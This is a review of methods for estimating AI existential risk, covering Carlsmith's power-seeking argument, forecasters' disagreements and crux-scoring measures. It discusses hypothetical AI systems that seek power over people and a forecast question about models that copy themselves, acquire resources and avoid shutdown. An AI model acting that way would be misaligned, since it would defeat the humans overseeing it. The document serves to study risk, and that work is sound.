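*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021), written at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, sets out a complete argument that AI will cause a catastrophe by 2070 and gives each premise a probability. The argument concerns "APS" (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. These outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from power over people.

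| Premise (by 2070) | Probability if the earlier premises are true | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build than ones that would seek power in unintended ways but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
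| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith leaves a 20% chance that premise 2 is false, because collections of specialized systems might do most of the work people want from AI. He expects that building an APS system with no tendency at all to seek power would be very difficult, but he gives premise 3 only 40%, partly because testing would reveal many problems and developers would have good reasons not to release a system they distrusted. Premise 4 could be false if smaller accidents prompted an adequate response first. On premise 5, he notes that a trillion dollars of damage is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina.

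He would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking catastrophes that don't fit all six premises. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to 40%, and his own central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. In May 2022, he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. His note announcing the change gives no new values for the premises, so readers can't tell which he had reconsidered.

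*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* later modeled the argument in the software Analytica and recommended using probability distributions to make the uncertainty explicit.

### Where the reviewers and superforecasters disagreed

Twelve people reviewed the report, and most gave their own probabilities for the premises. Their overall estimates ranged from 0.00002% (the philosopher David Thorstad) to more than 77% (Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group). The forecasting company Good Judgment later put the same questions to superforecasters, who answered alone, then discussed the questions and made final forecasts in May 2023. Carlsmith reports the results in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023). The table compares his probabilities with those of three reviewers, Leopold Aschenbrenner, Ben Garfinkel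 and Daniel Kokotajlo, and with the superforecasters' medians.

| Forecaster | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Product | Stated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5.1% | 5% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 44% | 65% |
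| Superforecasters | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 0.2% | 1% |

Aschenbrenner gave premises 2, 3 and 4 the same probabilities as Carlsmith. He expected APS systems to take longer and thought people could correct misbehaving ones relatively easily. He also thought uncorrected systems would probably have values only subtly different from human ones, or possibly better. His estimates on these three points were lower than Carlsmith's by factors of 2.6, 2 and 1.9, which multiply to a tenfold gap in their overall estimates.

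Garfinkel's total was almost the same as Aschenbrenner's, but he was much more skeptical about premise 3 because he found it plausible that developers could simply select for systems that don't seek power. If both became certain of premise 3, Garfinkel's total would rise to 2.7% and Aschenbrenner's only to 1.3%.

The superforecasters gave the first three premises a combined probability of 42%, compared with Carlsmith's 21%, but they gave the last three only 0.5%, compared with his 25%. So they largely accepted that people would build dangerous systems, but doubted that the damage would ever become so extreme. They also doubted that a permanent loss of human power would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith sees less reason to defer to forecasters on that last question, which he considers largely one of philosophy and ethics.

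The superforecasters' stated total of 1% is five times the product of their medians. This doesn't necessarily mean anyone made a mistake, because summarizing the panel's answers for each step before multiplying can give a different total from the one their individual answers imply, as in Morgan's example of two failures.

In *Superforecasting the premises*, Carlsmith says he changed his estimate only somewhat, because the superforecasters' written arguments had not persuaded him much and he was unsure how far to trust their numbers on such long-term questions. The map showed where the two sides disagreed, but this was not enough to resolve the disagreement.

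Some of these values may also be out of date. In 2023, the superforecasters gave AGI only a 40% chance of arriving by 2070. In LEAP's spring 2026 wave, superforecasters' middle estimate was that AGI would arrive in 2047, if it arrives this century. However, the two surveys defined AGI differently and had different respondents.

### Do long chains push the answer down?

Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, objects that multiplying the probabilities of many steps tends to produce an estimate that is much too low, an error known as the multi-stage fallacy. People like to look reasonably uncertain, so they give each step a probability near 50%. Almost regardless of the subject, six such steps multiply to about 1.6%, and three multiply to 12.5%.

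The mathematics is sound if each probability really assumes that the earlier steps happened. People tend not to adjust enough for this assumption. Suppose, with invented numbers, that society has a 50% chance of being competent at handling AI. In a competent society, each of three failures has a 10% chance, and in an incompetent one each has a 90% chance. Every failure considered alone has a 50% chance, and multiplying those gives 12.5%. But the true chance of all three is

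0.50 × 0.90³ + 0.50 × 0.10³ ≈ 36.5%

One failure is evidence that society is incompetent, so the probability should be 82% for the second failure given the first, and 89% for the third given the first two. Someone who left both near 50% would underestimate the overall risk by a factor of almost three.

Soares admits he may have made this mistake himself. He gave the premises in a three-premise version from Carlsmith's appendix 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. His quick estimates for the six-premise version came to about 69%.

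He also objects that only the catastrophe gets a long list of requirements. To illustrate, he reverses the argument and lists three things humanity might need to survive: at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and a competent research culture. Someone who gives these 50%, 75% and 60% would put survival at 22.5%. Assigning cautious probabilities to each step can therefore make either outcome look unlikely, depending on which one the analyst breaks into steps.

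Carlsmith replies to Soares that some claims do require many things to happen, so it is no fallacy to give a tiny probability to being struck by lightning during a shark attack just after winning the lottery. He thinks a good map should show exactly as many separate requirements as the claim has, and that a factor linking several steps, such as society's competence, should be its own premise. He also doubts that survival requires all three items on Soares's list, because humanity might, for example, get through with less than 20 years to prepare.

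Carlsmith did accept one of the correlations. He had been thinking of revising premise 5, because a world that has already suffered a trillion dollars of damage from power-seeking AI may be likely to suffer far worse. Raising only that premise's probability, from 40% to 80%, would double his total to about 10%.

The three-premise version in Carlsmith's appendix uses 65%, 35% and 20%, which also multiply to about 5%. The agreement is weak evidence against the objection, since he chose these values after settling on the six-premise ones and tried to make the two sets consistent. A fairer test would randomly assign new respondents to the short or the long version and compare the two groups' totals.

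*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) also multiplies the probabilities of many steps, but it defends this method differently. It applies the same steps to 2100, and several of the probabilities rise, such as the chance that someone invents the necessary algorithms, which goes from 60% to 85%. The paper concludes that its figure for 2043 is low because of the short deadline, not the method. A long chain of steps can give a higher answer with a later deadline, but both answers could still be too low.

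Researchers can ask respondents for the overall probability as well as the probability of each step, as the superforecasters' survey did. Kokotajlo's step probabilities multiplied to 44%, but he gave a total of 65%, which showed that he thought the steps understated the risk. An analyst who published only the products would have missed this.

### From a diagram to a calculator

In *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment*, Cottier and Shah (2019) tried to map a whole field instead of one argument. Their diagram has boxes for disputed hypotheses, such as whether existing machine learning methods will scale up to AGI and whether AI capabilities will jump suddenly. Arrows lead from these to possible catastrophes and to research approaches. A researcher who expects a sudden jump, which would leave little time to fix mistakes, can follow the arrows to approaches that require near-certainty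 of safety before deployment. The arrows represent evidence or loose connections rather than strict logic, and the diagram contains no probabilities.

Readers noticed that the diagram left out some important disputes, including when AGI will arrive and whether AI researchers will be careful without outside pressure. Cottier agreed that the second was a crux. The authors had limited the diagram to technical disputes that interested them, and it had little room for more arrows. When a reader questioned one arrow a few months later, Cottier was not sure why he had drawn it. Writing down a short reason for each arrow would have prevented this uncertainty.

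The *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) expanded the diagram into a larger model, using a literature review and discussions with experts. The team built the model in software that could accept probability estimates, but collecting those estimates from experts was still mostly at the planning stage when they introduced the project. Mapping the hypotheses was already a large job, and a model with dozens of connected boxes requires far more estimates than Carlsmith's six.

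A 2026 project at AI Safety Camp, a research program, made a much simpler map. Herrington (2026), in *We made a map of the doom debate*, explains that the team wanted a structure people could accept whatever they believed about AI, so it used only splits that are true by definition, such as worlds where AI makes a catastrophe more likely and worlds where it doesn't. Users enter their own estimates of how likely each kind of world is and how likely a catastrophe would be in it, and the site calculates the weighted average.

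Users can divide the AI worlds further by whether most of the danger comes from one AI system or several. They can then divide the single-system worlds by whether the system has an internal model of the danger it is causing, and whether it expects the danger to occur. Users can enter ranges instead of single values, and the site shows which entries affect the total most.

The site can also compare two users' worldviews. In Herrington's example, one user thinks catastrophe has a 10% chance in worlds with several dangerous AIs, and the other thinks 15%. Adopting the higher figure would raise the first user's overall probability of catastrophe by 2.2 percentage points, and adopting the lower one would reduce the second user's by 2.4. The effects differ because the first user thinks such a world has about a 44% chance and the second about 48%. Agreeing on a single entry can also widen the gap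 between two users' overall probabilities. If one user is more pessimistic overall but more optimistic about that entry, adopting the other's figure raises her overall probability further.

Several readers thought the map had the wrong questions. One thought it mattered little whether an AI has an internal model of the danger, and wanted questions about how fast capabilities will grow, whether current safety methods will keep working, and whether governments will take extinction seriously. Another wanted to enter a probability for a treaty banning sufficiently powerful AI. This may be partly because the team used neutral splits, and a split that everybody accepts doesn't necessarily explain why their forecasts differ.

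The site includes ready-made worldviews for prominent people, but an AI system estimated them from public statements and the people have not endorsed them. A user who compares their own worldview with one sees how their views differ from the AI system's guess at that person's views.

### How Koçak and colleagues extracted arguments from a podcast

All these maps depend on someone reading the debate and choosing the premises. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to do this for nearly all of the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, released between April 2018 and March 2026. The podcast interviews many leading AI researchers and executives at length. They released the study in 2025 and revised it in September 2026.

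They sort premises into five types.

| Type | What it states | Example from a guest |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | What is or was true | No complex software has stayed free of bugs forever (Roman Yampolskiy, implied) |
| Forecast | What will happen | Superintelligence will emerge gradually (Yann LeCun) |
| Causal | What brings about or prevents something | Good AIs can be used against rogue ones (LeCun) |
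| Definitional | What a term means or includes | Permanent control of superintelligence is like a perpetual safety machine (Yampolskiy) |
| Evaluative | What is good or bad | Human company is preferable to an AI's (Andrew Huberman) |

Three symbols join the premises into a chain. A plus sign marks premises that work together, a double arrow points from premises to what they imply, and a caret marks a value judgment about the preceding claim. For example, a plus sign joins Yampolskiy's implied fact about software to his claim that guaranteeing permanent AI safety would require software with no bugs for a century or more.

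DeepSeek and Claude separately summarized each guest's views on the effects of AI, then extracted conclusions and the premises behind them. At each step, GPT-4.1 compared their answers with the source material and made the final decision. This produced 1,943 relevant conclusions, usually supported by four to seven premises each. For 76% of the conclusions, the models had to supply at least one premise the speaker had left unstated. Speakers left 42.5% of their value judgments unstated, compared with about 9% of their factual claims.

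To compare opposing speakers, the models paired each optimistic conclusion on a topic with each pessimistic one and checked whether the same person could hold both. If not, they looked for the specific claims on which the two chains of argument contradicted each other, which the study calls divergences. A divergence is derivative if it would disappear once the speakers settled another one, and otherwise it is a root.

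LeCun, who thinks catastrophic AI risks are overstated, and Yampolskiy, who thinks permanent control is impossible, had seven divergences, three of them roots:

- Will capabilities arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep up? (forecast)
- Could good AIs undo the harm done by rogue ones? (causal)
- Does the historical pattern of countermeasures to new technology apply when there is no second chance? (factual)

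The models traced the other four questions back to the forecast about gradual progress. One was whether repeated improvement makes AI safe, as it did with jet engines. According to the study, both men treat human extinction as unacceptable, so their dispute is not about values.

This example also shows how much the labels depend on judgment. The causal and factual roots both rest on Yampolskiy's claim that an existential disaster allows no second chance, so settling that claim might remove both. The question about countermeasures is labeled factual, but it is close to a forecast because it concerns whether a past pattern will continue. The two men could agree that progress will be gradual and still disagree about whether anyone can verify that a self-modifying system is safe.

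### What the podcast guests disagreed about

For existential risk, the models compared 9,182 pairs of chains and found conflicting conclusions in 82% of them, along with 12,761 root divergences. Koçak and colleagues then compared each premise type's average share of the root divergences with its share of all premises in the two chains. The two shares would match if people were equally likely to disagree over any premise. The table also gives the results for the debate about jobs.

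| Type | Existential risk: roots | Existential risk: premises | Jobs: roots | Jobs: premises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 40.1% | 28.6% | 37.8% | 29.0% |
| Forecast | 25.7% | 10.7% | 47.8% | 18.9% |
| Factual | 19.0% | 38.6% | 7.5% | 33.8% |
| Evaluative | 11.1% | 16.6% | 6.7% | 15.8% |

Definitions account for the small remainder. Speakers on both sides cited many facts but seldom disputed them. Two-thirds of the root disagreements about existential risk were about how things work or what will happen. In the jobs debate, nearly half were about what will happen, mainly whether AI will create new work as earlier technologies did.

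In the debate about AI companions, by contrast, only 26% of the opposing pairs really contradicted each other, and values made up 33.4% of the divergences, compared with 25.6% of the premises. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded a chatbot company, said she had measured reductions in loneliness. Huberman, a neuroscientist, did not contest them but questioned whether comfort from an artificial partner should count as the same good. This debate had only 65 opposing conclusions, so the excess of value disputes could be due to chance.

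Research could narrow the causal disputes and time will settle many of the forecasts, but neither will settle what counts as real companionship.

The percentages count disagreements but don't measure how much each one affects a forecast. Measuring that requires the numerical crux scores described in the next section. A single dispute about values can change a forecast substantially. For example, Carlsmith regards his sixth premise as largely ethical, and the superforecasters' lower probability for it cut their product by more than half compared with using his.

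The models also grouped chains that rely on the same causal story, finding 38 optimistic and 32 pessimistic stories about existential risk. The main pessimistic story, in which a misaligned superintelligence pursues goals that leave no place for people, appeared in 14 chains from 12 speakers. Ten speakers argued that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence, and six chains relied on the claim that AI lacks dangerous drives because it is designed rather than evolved. Koçak and colleagues did the final step themselves, matching the two sides' stories to shared questions.

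### How reliable is the extraction?

Two doctoral students checked the chains from 30 summaries. At least one of them was only partly satisfied with 11 of the 109 chains in the November 2025 version. Both fully accepted 196 of the 200 chains in the June 2026 version, and neither found anything invented.

This is encouraging, but the students compared the chains with summaries that language models had written, not with the original interviews. They used the same 30 summaries both times, so the second check was not a fresh test. They also judged finished chains, and people may accept a chain that they would not have produced themselves. They did not check the later steps, in which the models decide whether a disagreement is causal or factual, and whether it is root or derivative. For those steps, the study reports how often the models agreed with one another. The 40.1% figure depends on these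 unchecked decisions.

The thousands of pairs can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. The existential-risk results come from 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions, each appearing in many pairs. Koçak and colleagues allow for this by resampling conclusions instead of pairs. Causal disputes still exceed their expected share by 6.4 to 16.9 percentage points, so the pattern is unlikely to come from one or two speakers.

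Resampling cannot correct for the choice of podcast. One host selected the guests and asked the questions, and his interest in science and technology may have led them to use more causal than moral reasoning. A podcast about labor rights or religion might produce a different mix. The study also covers only what guests said in public, which may not be what convinced them.

The models infer unstated premises on the assumption that the speaker's argument is coherent, which can make a weak argument look more complete than it was. But leaving these premises out would hide many value judgments. Koçak and colleagues respond to the worry that speakers leave moral conflicts unstated by citing the adversarial collaboration between the two camps on AI risk, which also traced the dispute mainly to forecasts and causal beliefs. In an expert panel, a simpler remedy is to show each respondent the extracted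 chain and ask for corrections.

Researchers can also ask a model to write an imaginary debate between forecasters. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) includes a prompt that describes one forecaster who assigns a high probability and another who assigns a low one. The model writes three or four exchanges between them, each more specific than the last, then lists the factual questions on which they differed. This needs no transcripts, so it could give an expert panel a quick first list of questions. But real forecasters may disagree for reasons missing from the model's debate.

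### Language models in an adversarial collaboration

Mellers, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, used extracted arguments to help settle a dispute between two camps of psychologists, with both camps present. The camps disagreed about whether people overestimate the share of minority faces in a picture even more when the faces belong to a group that is also a minority in the viewers' own community.

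Language models extracted each side's claims, organized them to show the central disagreements, and drafted possible experiments. The researchers refined the designs and preregistered two experiments, which varied the ethnicity of the minority faces and of the participants' communities. Participants overestimated the minority's share, more so when the group was also a minority where they lived. After seeing the results, the two camps were closer in their confidence in the main hypotheses.

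Mellers and colleagues did not run a comparison group without AI, so nobody can tell how much the models contributed. The researchers suggest that an AI tool can lower the cost of such projects and make the process seem fairer because it is neutral. Most of the persuasion may have come from the experiments. LeCun and Yampolskiy could use the same procedure to agree on a list of their differences, but no experiment this year could show them whether a superintelligence would remain under control. They would have to look for smaller questions that can be answered sooner and whose answers ought to change their minds.

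## How to measure a crux

People often look for cruxes with an informal method called "double crux", which the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) developed for its reasoning workshops. Two people who disagree look for a claim that would change both of their minds. The method produces candidates but gives no way to rank them. The Forecasting Research Institute has since devised scores for ranking them.

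### Double crux

In CFAR's example, one person thinks middle school students should wear uniforms and another thinks they shouldn't. They look for a second claim they disagree about, such as that uniforms make it harder for rich and poor students to judge one another by their clothes. This second claim is a double crux if the supporter would give up on uniforms after learning it was false, and the opponent would accept them after learning it was true.

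The two people begin by defining their terms and choosing a specific case, because some disputes disappear once both sides use the terms the same way. Each person lists their cruxes before hearing the other's, and then they compare lists. When they find a candidate crux, they imagine each answer to it and check whether their views would change. If the claim is still too vague to test, they repeat the process until they reach something they can research. CFAR counts the exercise as a success when both accept the same if-then statement, even if nobody has checked the facts.

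Many beliefs don't rest on a single claim. CFAR concedes that each person may have "eight co-cruxes of which any five are sufficient". The CFAR handbook version of Sabien's *Double Crux* requires only that the claim could change either person's mind. It extends the method to people who are 60% and 90% sure of the same thing, and notes that the method has not yet been formally studied.

The looser definition covers more disagreements, but it counts almost any relevant claim as a crux, whether the claim would lower a person's confidence from 90% to 89% or from 90% to 10%. Neither definition accounts for how likely the mind-changing answer is. A test is of little use if both people are nearly certain it will go well, even if a bad result would transform their views.

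Some of this looseness carries over into work on language models. The instructions for generating cruxes in *CruxBench* (2026) describe the ideal crux as a subquestion whose answer makes two forecasters more likely to agree. One prompt in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* asks the model to consider what evidence would dramatically change its own estimate, then to name the questions that would split forecasters into camps. A question can easily pass one of these tests and fail another, so the institute scores a question's effect on one person's forecast separately from its effect on a disagreement.

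### Value of information

The calculation starts with three forecasts. Let U be the event in the ultimate question, meaning the larger question that the crux bears on, such as whether AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100. Let C be the event in the possible crux. Respondents give P(U), P(C) and P(U|C), the probability of U if C happens. Researchers can then work out the probability of U if C doesn't happen, because the four numbers have to satisfy

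P(U) = P(C) × P(U|C) + P(not C) × P(U|not C)

This is the weighted average used earlier for the two camps' forecasts. It means nobody can coherently expect to be persuaded in one particular direction. Partway through the study by Rosenberg and colleagues, one skeptic saw about a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change their forecast, almost certainly upward. The skeptic then realized that the forecast was probably already too low and raised it tenfold.

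Value of information (VOI) is how much a person expects their log score on U to improve once they know whether C happened. The log score is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to the actual outcome, so it penalizes confident mistakes heavily. The technical appendices by Rosenberg and colleagues and by McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, define VOI in the same way:

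VOI = P(C) × D[P(U|C), P(U)] + P(not C) × D[P(U|not C), P(U)]

where D(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log[(1 − p)/(1 − q)]

D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the log score that someone would lose on average by forecasting q when the right probability was p.

The best possible question would reveal whether U itself happens. Its VOI equals the entropy of the current forecast, a measure of uncertainty that is highest at 50% and falls to zero at 0% and 100%:

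H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

The percentage of maximum (POM) is VOI divided by this entropy. It ranges from 0%, for a question from which the person would learn nothing about U, to 100%, for a question whose answer would settle U completely.

Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the scale with two people who each give a crux, C, a 20% chance of happening. The concerned person puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% and would move to 6.2% if C happened and 29.7% if it didn't. The skeptic starts at 1% and would move to 3.37% if C happened and 0.41% if it didn't. If VOI is the expected fall in entropy, calculated with base-10 logarithms, the scores are as follows.

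| | Concerned | Skeptic |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy now | 0.2442 | 0.02432 |
| Entropy if C happens | 0.1009 | 0.06401 |
| Entropy if C doesn't happen | 0.2642 | 0.01156 |
| Average entropy afterward | 0.2315 | 0.02205 |
| VOI | 0.0127 | 0.00227 |
| POM | 5.2% | 9.3% |

These match the published figures apart from rounding. Rosenberg and colleagues found a median POM of 5.29% in the concerned group and 9.53% among the skeptics, using each participant's most informative question. They designed the examples to be roughly equivalent. Under the coherence rule, the skeptic's 0.41% should be 0.4075%, and that correction alone raises the score from 9.3% to 9.5%.

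D matches the fall in entropy only when averaged over both answers. If C happens, the skeptic's entropy more than doubles, because at 3.37% she is less sure than before that there will be no catastrophe. She has still learned something, so D is positive. In a footnote, McCaslin and colleagues equate D with the fall in entropy for a positive answer alone. This example contradicts that, but the slip doesn't affect their formula for VOI.

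In absolute terms, the skeptic's VOI is less than a fifth of the concerned person's, because someone at 1% has less uncertainty to remove. POM corrects for this. McCaslin and colleagues give the extreme case of a person who puts U at one in a million. Under the coherence rule, that person can have at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of ever reaching 0.1%, so even their best question has a tiny VOI.

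### Why dramatic events can score low

VOI weights each update by how likely the person thinks it is. One of the most alarming possibilities for the skeptics was that AI would cause two disasters by 2030, the second much larger than the first. Their median forecasts were a 0.25% chance that this would happen and a 1.3% chance of existential catastrophe if it did, compared with their current forecast of about 0.1%. If the disasters happened, someone with exactly these forecasts would raise their estimate of existential catastrophe 13-fold, but the question would score only 0.7% of the maximum VOI. If the same person gave the disasters a 5% chance, it would score 17%.

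An event with a low score can therefore still deserve attention. Rosenberg and colleagues list such events separately as "red flags", ranked by the size of the update alone. A government writing an emergency plan might care more about that list, while a research funder choosing which question to study would usually prefer VOI.

The score also relies on the respondent's own estimate of P(C), which may be wrong. As a check, Rosenberg and colleagues recalculated the skeptics' VOI using the concerned group's probabilities for each crux but the skeptics' own updates. One question rose from eighth place to second. It asked whether evaluators would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. If the concerned group is right about how likely that conclusion is, the skeptics will learn more from the answer than they expect.

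### Convergent and divergent cruxes

A question can teach two people a lot and leave them as far apart as ever. Value of discrimination (VOD) measures how much the answer is expected to narrow the gap between them. The gap between forecasts *a* and *b* is

G(*a*, *b*) = D(*a*, *b*) + D(*b*, *a*)

This is what the first person would gain by adopting the second's forecast if the second were right, plus the reverse. VOD is the gap now minus the average gap after the answer:

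VOD = G now − [*q* × G if C happens + (1 − *q*) × G if C doesn't happen]

POM VOD is VOD as a share of the current gap between the two people. A positive VOD marks a convergent crux, which should bring them closer together, and a negative VOD marks a divergent crux.

The formula needs a single probability, *q*, for C, but the two people may disagree about that too. The institute combines their estimates by multiplying their odds and taking the square root. In the study, a skeptic with the alias Blake put the chance of a positive answer to the question about evaluators at 15%, and Yael, from the concerned group, put it at 31.5%. Their odds are 0.176 and 0.460, which combine to 0.285, or a probability of 22.2%.

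| | Blake | Yael | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2100, now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If evaluators find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

The POM VOD is 5.35%. Rosenberg and colleagues translate this into an expected difference of 21.48 percentage points, apparently by reducing 22.7 by 5.35%. Weighting the two later differences by 22.2% and 77.8% instead gives 21.66 points, a reduction of 4.6%. The results differ slightly because the POM VOD is a percentage of G, not of the difference in points.

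Blake and Yael would both become more worried after a positive answer and less worried after a negative one, but nearly all the change would be in Yael's forecast. By the coherence rule, Yael expects to stay at 22.9% on average, so the expected difference would remain 22.7 points if it were calculated with Yael's own 31.5% for the crux. The expected difference shrinks only because Blake is more doubtful than Yael that evaluators will find the abilities, which makes the reassuring answer more likely under the compromise probability than under Yael's own.

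The same mechanism can produce a divergent crux. Riley, a concerned participant at 30%, would fall to 15% if at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates of the risk by 2030, and would rise to about 33.8% otherwise. Claire, a skeptic at 0.0000001%, would keep the same estimate in either case. Riley thinks there is a 20% chance that the researchers will change their minds and Claire thinks there is a 1% chance, so the compromise probability is 4.8%. The expected difference between Riley and Claire grows from 30 to 32.9 points, and the POM VOD is −10.33%. The crux is divergent only on average, because the difference would halve if the researchers did change their minds.

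In an ideal convergent crux, two people agree about what each answer would mean but disagree about how likely each answer is. In an invented example from Rosenberg and colleagues, Alice puts the probability of extinction at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%. Both would say 90% if AI caused an explosion in economic growth by 2030, and both would say less than 1% if it didn't. Alice gives the explosion a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%. Learning whether the explosion happened would remove 99.3% of their disagreement.

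The invented test described earlier is the opposite case, because the two camps agree on the chance of an alarming result but disagree on what it would mean. The test scores about 21% of maximum VOI for the first camp and 7% for the second, better than most real questions in the study. Researchers choosing questions by VOI alone would therefore rate it highly, even though its POM VOD of about −7% would rule it out for reconciling the camps.

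### Problems with the measurements

The coherence rule catches some careless answers. Rosenberg and colleagues use the example of someone who gives Alice a 1% chance of leaving work on time, a 10% chance of getting out of her meeting by 5:30, and a 50% chance of leaving on time if she gets out by then. The last two answers imply at least a 5% chance of leaving on time, so the 1% forecast would require a negative probability if the meeting runs late. The researchers asked participants to revise such answers. Of 647 sets of forecasts, the researchers discarded six that stayed incoherent and seven that implied a probability of exactly 0% or 100% when C didn't happen. Four of the 13 discarded sets came from the question that scored highest among the skeptics.

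Random numbers would sometimes pass the check, so passing doesn't prove that an answer was thoughtful. The Forecasting Research Institute's published data and code, *adversarial-collab*, show that participants also revised P(U) during the project, so one person's scores for two questions may start from different values of P(U).

Respondents may also understand the condition differently. When asked for the risk if governments pass strict AI rules, one person may estimate only the effect of the rules. Another may reason that governments would pass such rules only if AI had become frightening, and give a higher number. Rosenberg and colleagues think most participants reasoned in the second way, so a higher forecast doesn't mean the forecaster thinks the rules are harmful. People can also picture different versions of the same event. When asked about an AI that "resists shutdown", a worried respondent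 may imagine it defying a government, while a skeptic imagines a technicality in a laboratory. They would then seem to disagree about what the event means, even if they would react the same way to any particular incident.

Very small probabilities are a problem because each extra zero changes the logarithm substantially. One skeptic admitted to adding or removing zeros "with frankly very little in the way of logic". Another began at 0.0000001%, the same figure as Claire's, and later changed it to 0.0001%, explaining that the first number was a typo. The same correction to Claire's forecast would leave her about 30 points from Riley but reduce G by a third. The POM VOD would hardly change, at about −10.8%, which is a good reason to report it alongside the raw score.

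The choice of scoring rule can reverse a ranking of cruxes. Rosenberg and colleagues prefer logarithms because they think a move from 0.1% to 0.2% is often more significant than one from 15% to 18%. Under the squared penalty described earlier, the uncertainty in a forecast is *p*(1 − *p*), and the concerned person's crux in the worked example removes 4.7% of it while the skeptic's removes only 1.4%. The skeptic's crux is therefore less than a third as good as the concerned person's by this measure, though it was almost twice as good by the log measure. The squared measure seems better suited to someone weighing the cost of a safeguard against expected losses, who may care about percentage points, but a report could print both.

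Using group medians in these formulas can mislead, because each median may come from a different person. On a ten-minute version of the evaluators question, the concerned group's medians were a 40% chance of a positive answer, a 20% risk of catastrophe if the answer was positive and a 12% risk otherwise. These imply a current forecast of 15.2%, but the group's median forecast was 25% at the start of the project and 20% at the end. The question about two AI disasters would score 0.7% for someone who held all the skeptics' median views, but the median of the skeptics' actual scores was 0.01%. Averages have the same problem, and McCaslin and colleagues warn that the average updates in their summary diagram don't reproduce their average POM scores. Researchers should calculate each person's score first and then summarize the scores, as both studies did.

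With 11 people in each group, chance also affects the rankings. Rosenberg and colleagues checked them with a bootstrap, the resampling method described earlier. The concerned group's top questions nearly always stayed near the top. The skeptics' best question beat each rival in about 75% of the samples, and the order of many weaker questions was mostly noise.

All these scores depend on people predicting how they will react to news, and there is reason to doubt that they can. Sabien warns that two people may settle a crux and one of them may then find that their original belief hasn't changed, perhaps because it also rested on reasons nobody had mentioned. During the eight-week project, one concerned participant lowered a forecast from 21% to 18% after thinking harder about regulation, which had not really been part of their original reasoning. Conditional forecasts made earlier could not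 have taken this into account.

McCaslin and colleagues propose checking, as questions begin to resolve in 2030, whether forecasters update as they said they would. If researchers compare only a 2023 forecast with a 2030 one, the result will be hard to interpret, because seven years of other news will also have affected the later forecast. Asking forecasters again shortly before and just after each question resolves would isolate the answer's effect much better.

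## What the two camps on AI risk learned from working together

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman introduced the term "adversarial collaboration" for an alternative to the usual academic exchange of published critiques and replies. Each side must first describe the other's view fairly, often with the help of a neutral umpire. The two sides then agree in advance on what kinds of evidence should bring their views closer together.

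Participants in adversarial collaborations rarely abandon their original theory, even when the project produces new data. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, participants reported whether they or their opponents had changed their beliefs. About 34% reported a change, 24% reported none, and 41% gave more complicated answers. One scholar in this last group said the studies had shown when each side's intuition holds.

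No experiment can settle whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore had the two camps look for earlier events that would change their forecasts.

### From a tournament to a smaller study

The 2023 study followed the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 domain experts and superforecasters took part, and the institute rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views.

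Readers offered several explanations. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants were new to the arguments about AI extinction and had too little time to absorb them. Peter McCluskey, who took part, noticed no one with substantial expertise in machine learning. The 2023 study was partly a test of these explanations. It had fewer participants, gave them more time and covered a single subject.

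For the skeptic camp, Rosenberg and colleagues recruited nine superforecasters and two domain experts from the tournament who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% and explained their forecasts well. For the concerned camp, they chose 11 people they expected to forecast more than 10%. These were AI safety researchers and well-informed generalists, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the study's funder. Because of this selection, the camps' starting medians of 0.10% and 25% differed by a factor of 250, compared with a factor of eight between the medians of the tournament's groups. The 2023 question was also slightly broader than the tournament's, because it counted a collapse lasting at least a million years as well as extinction.

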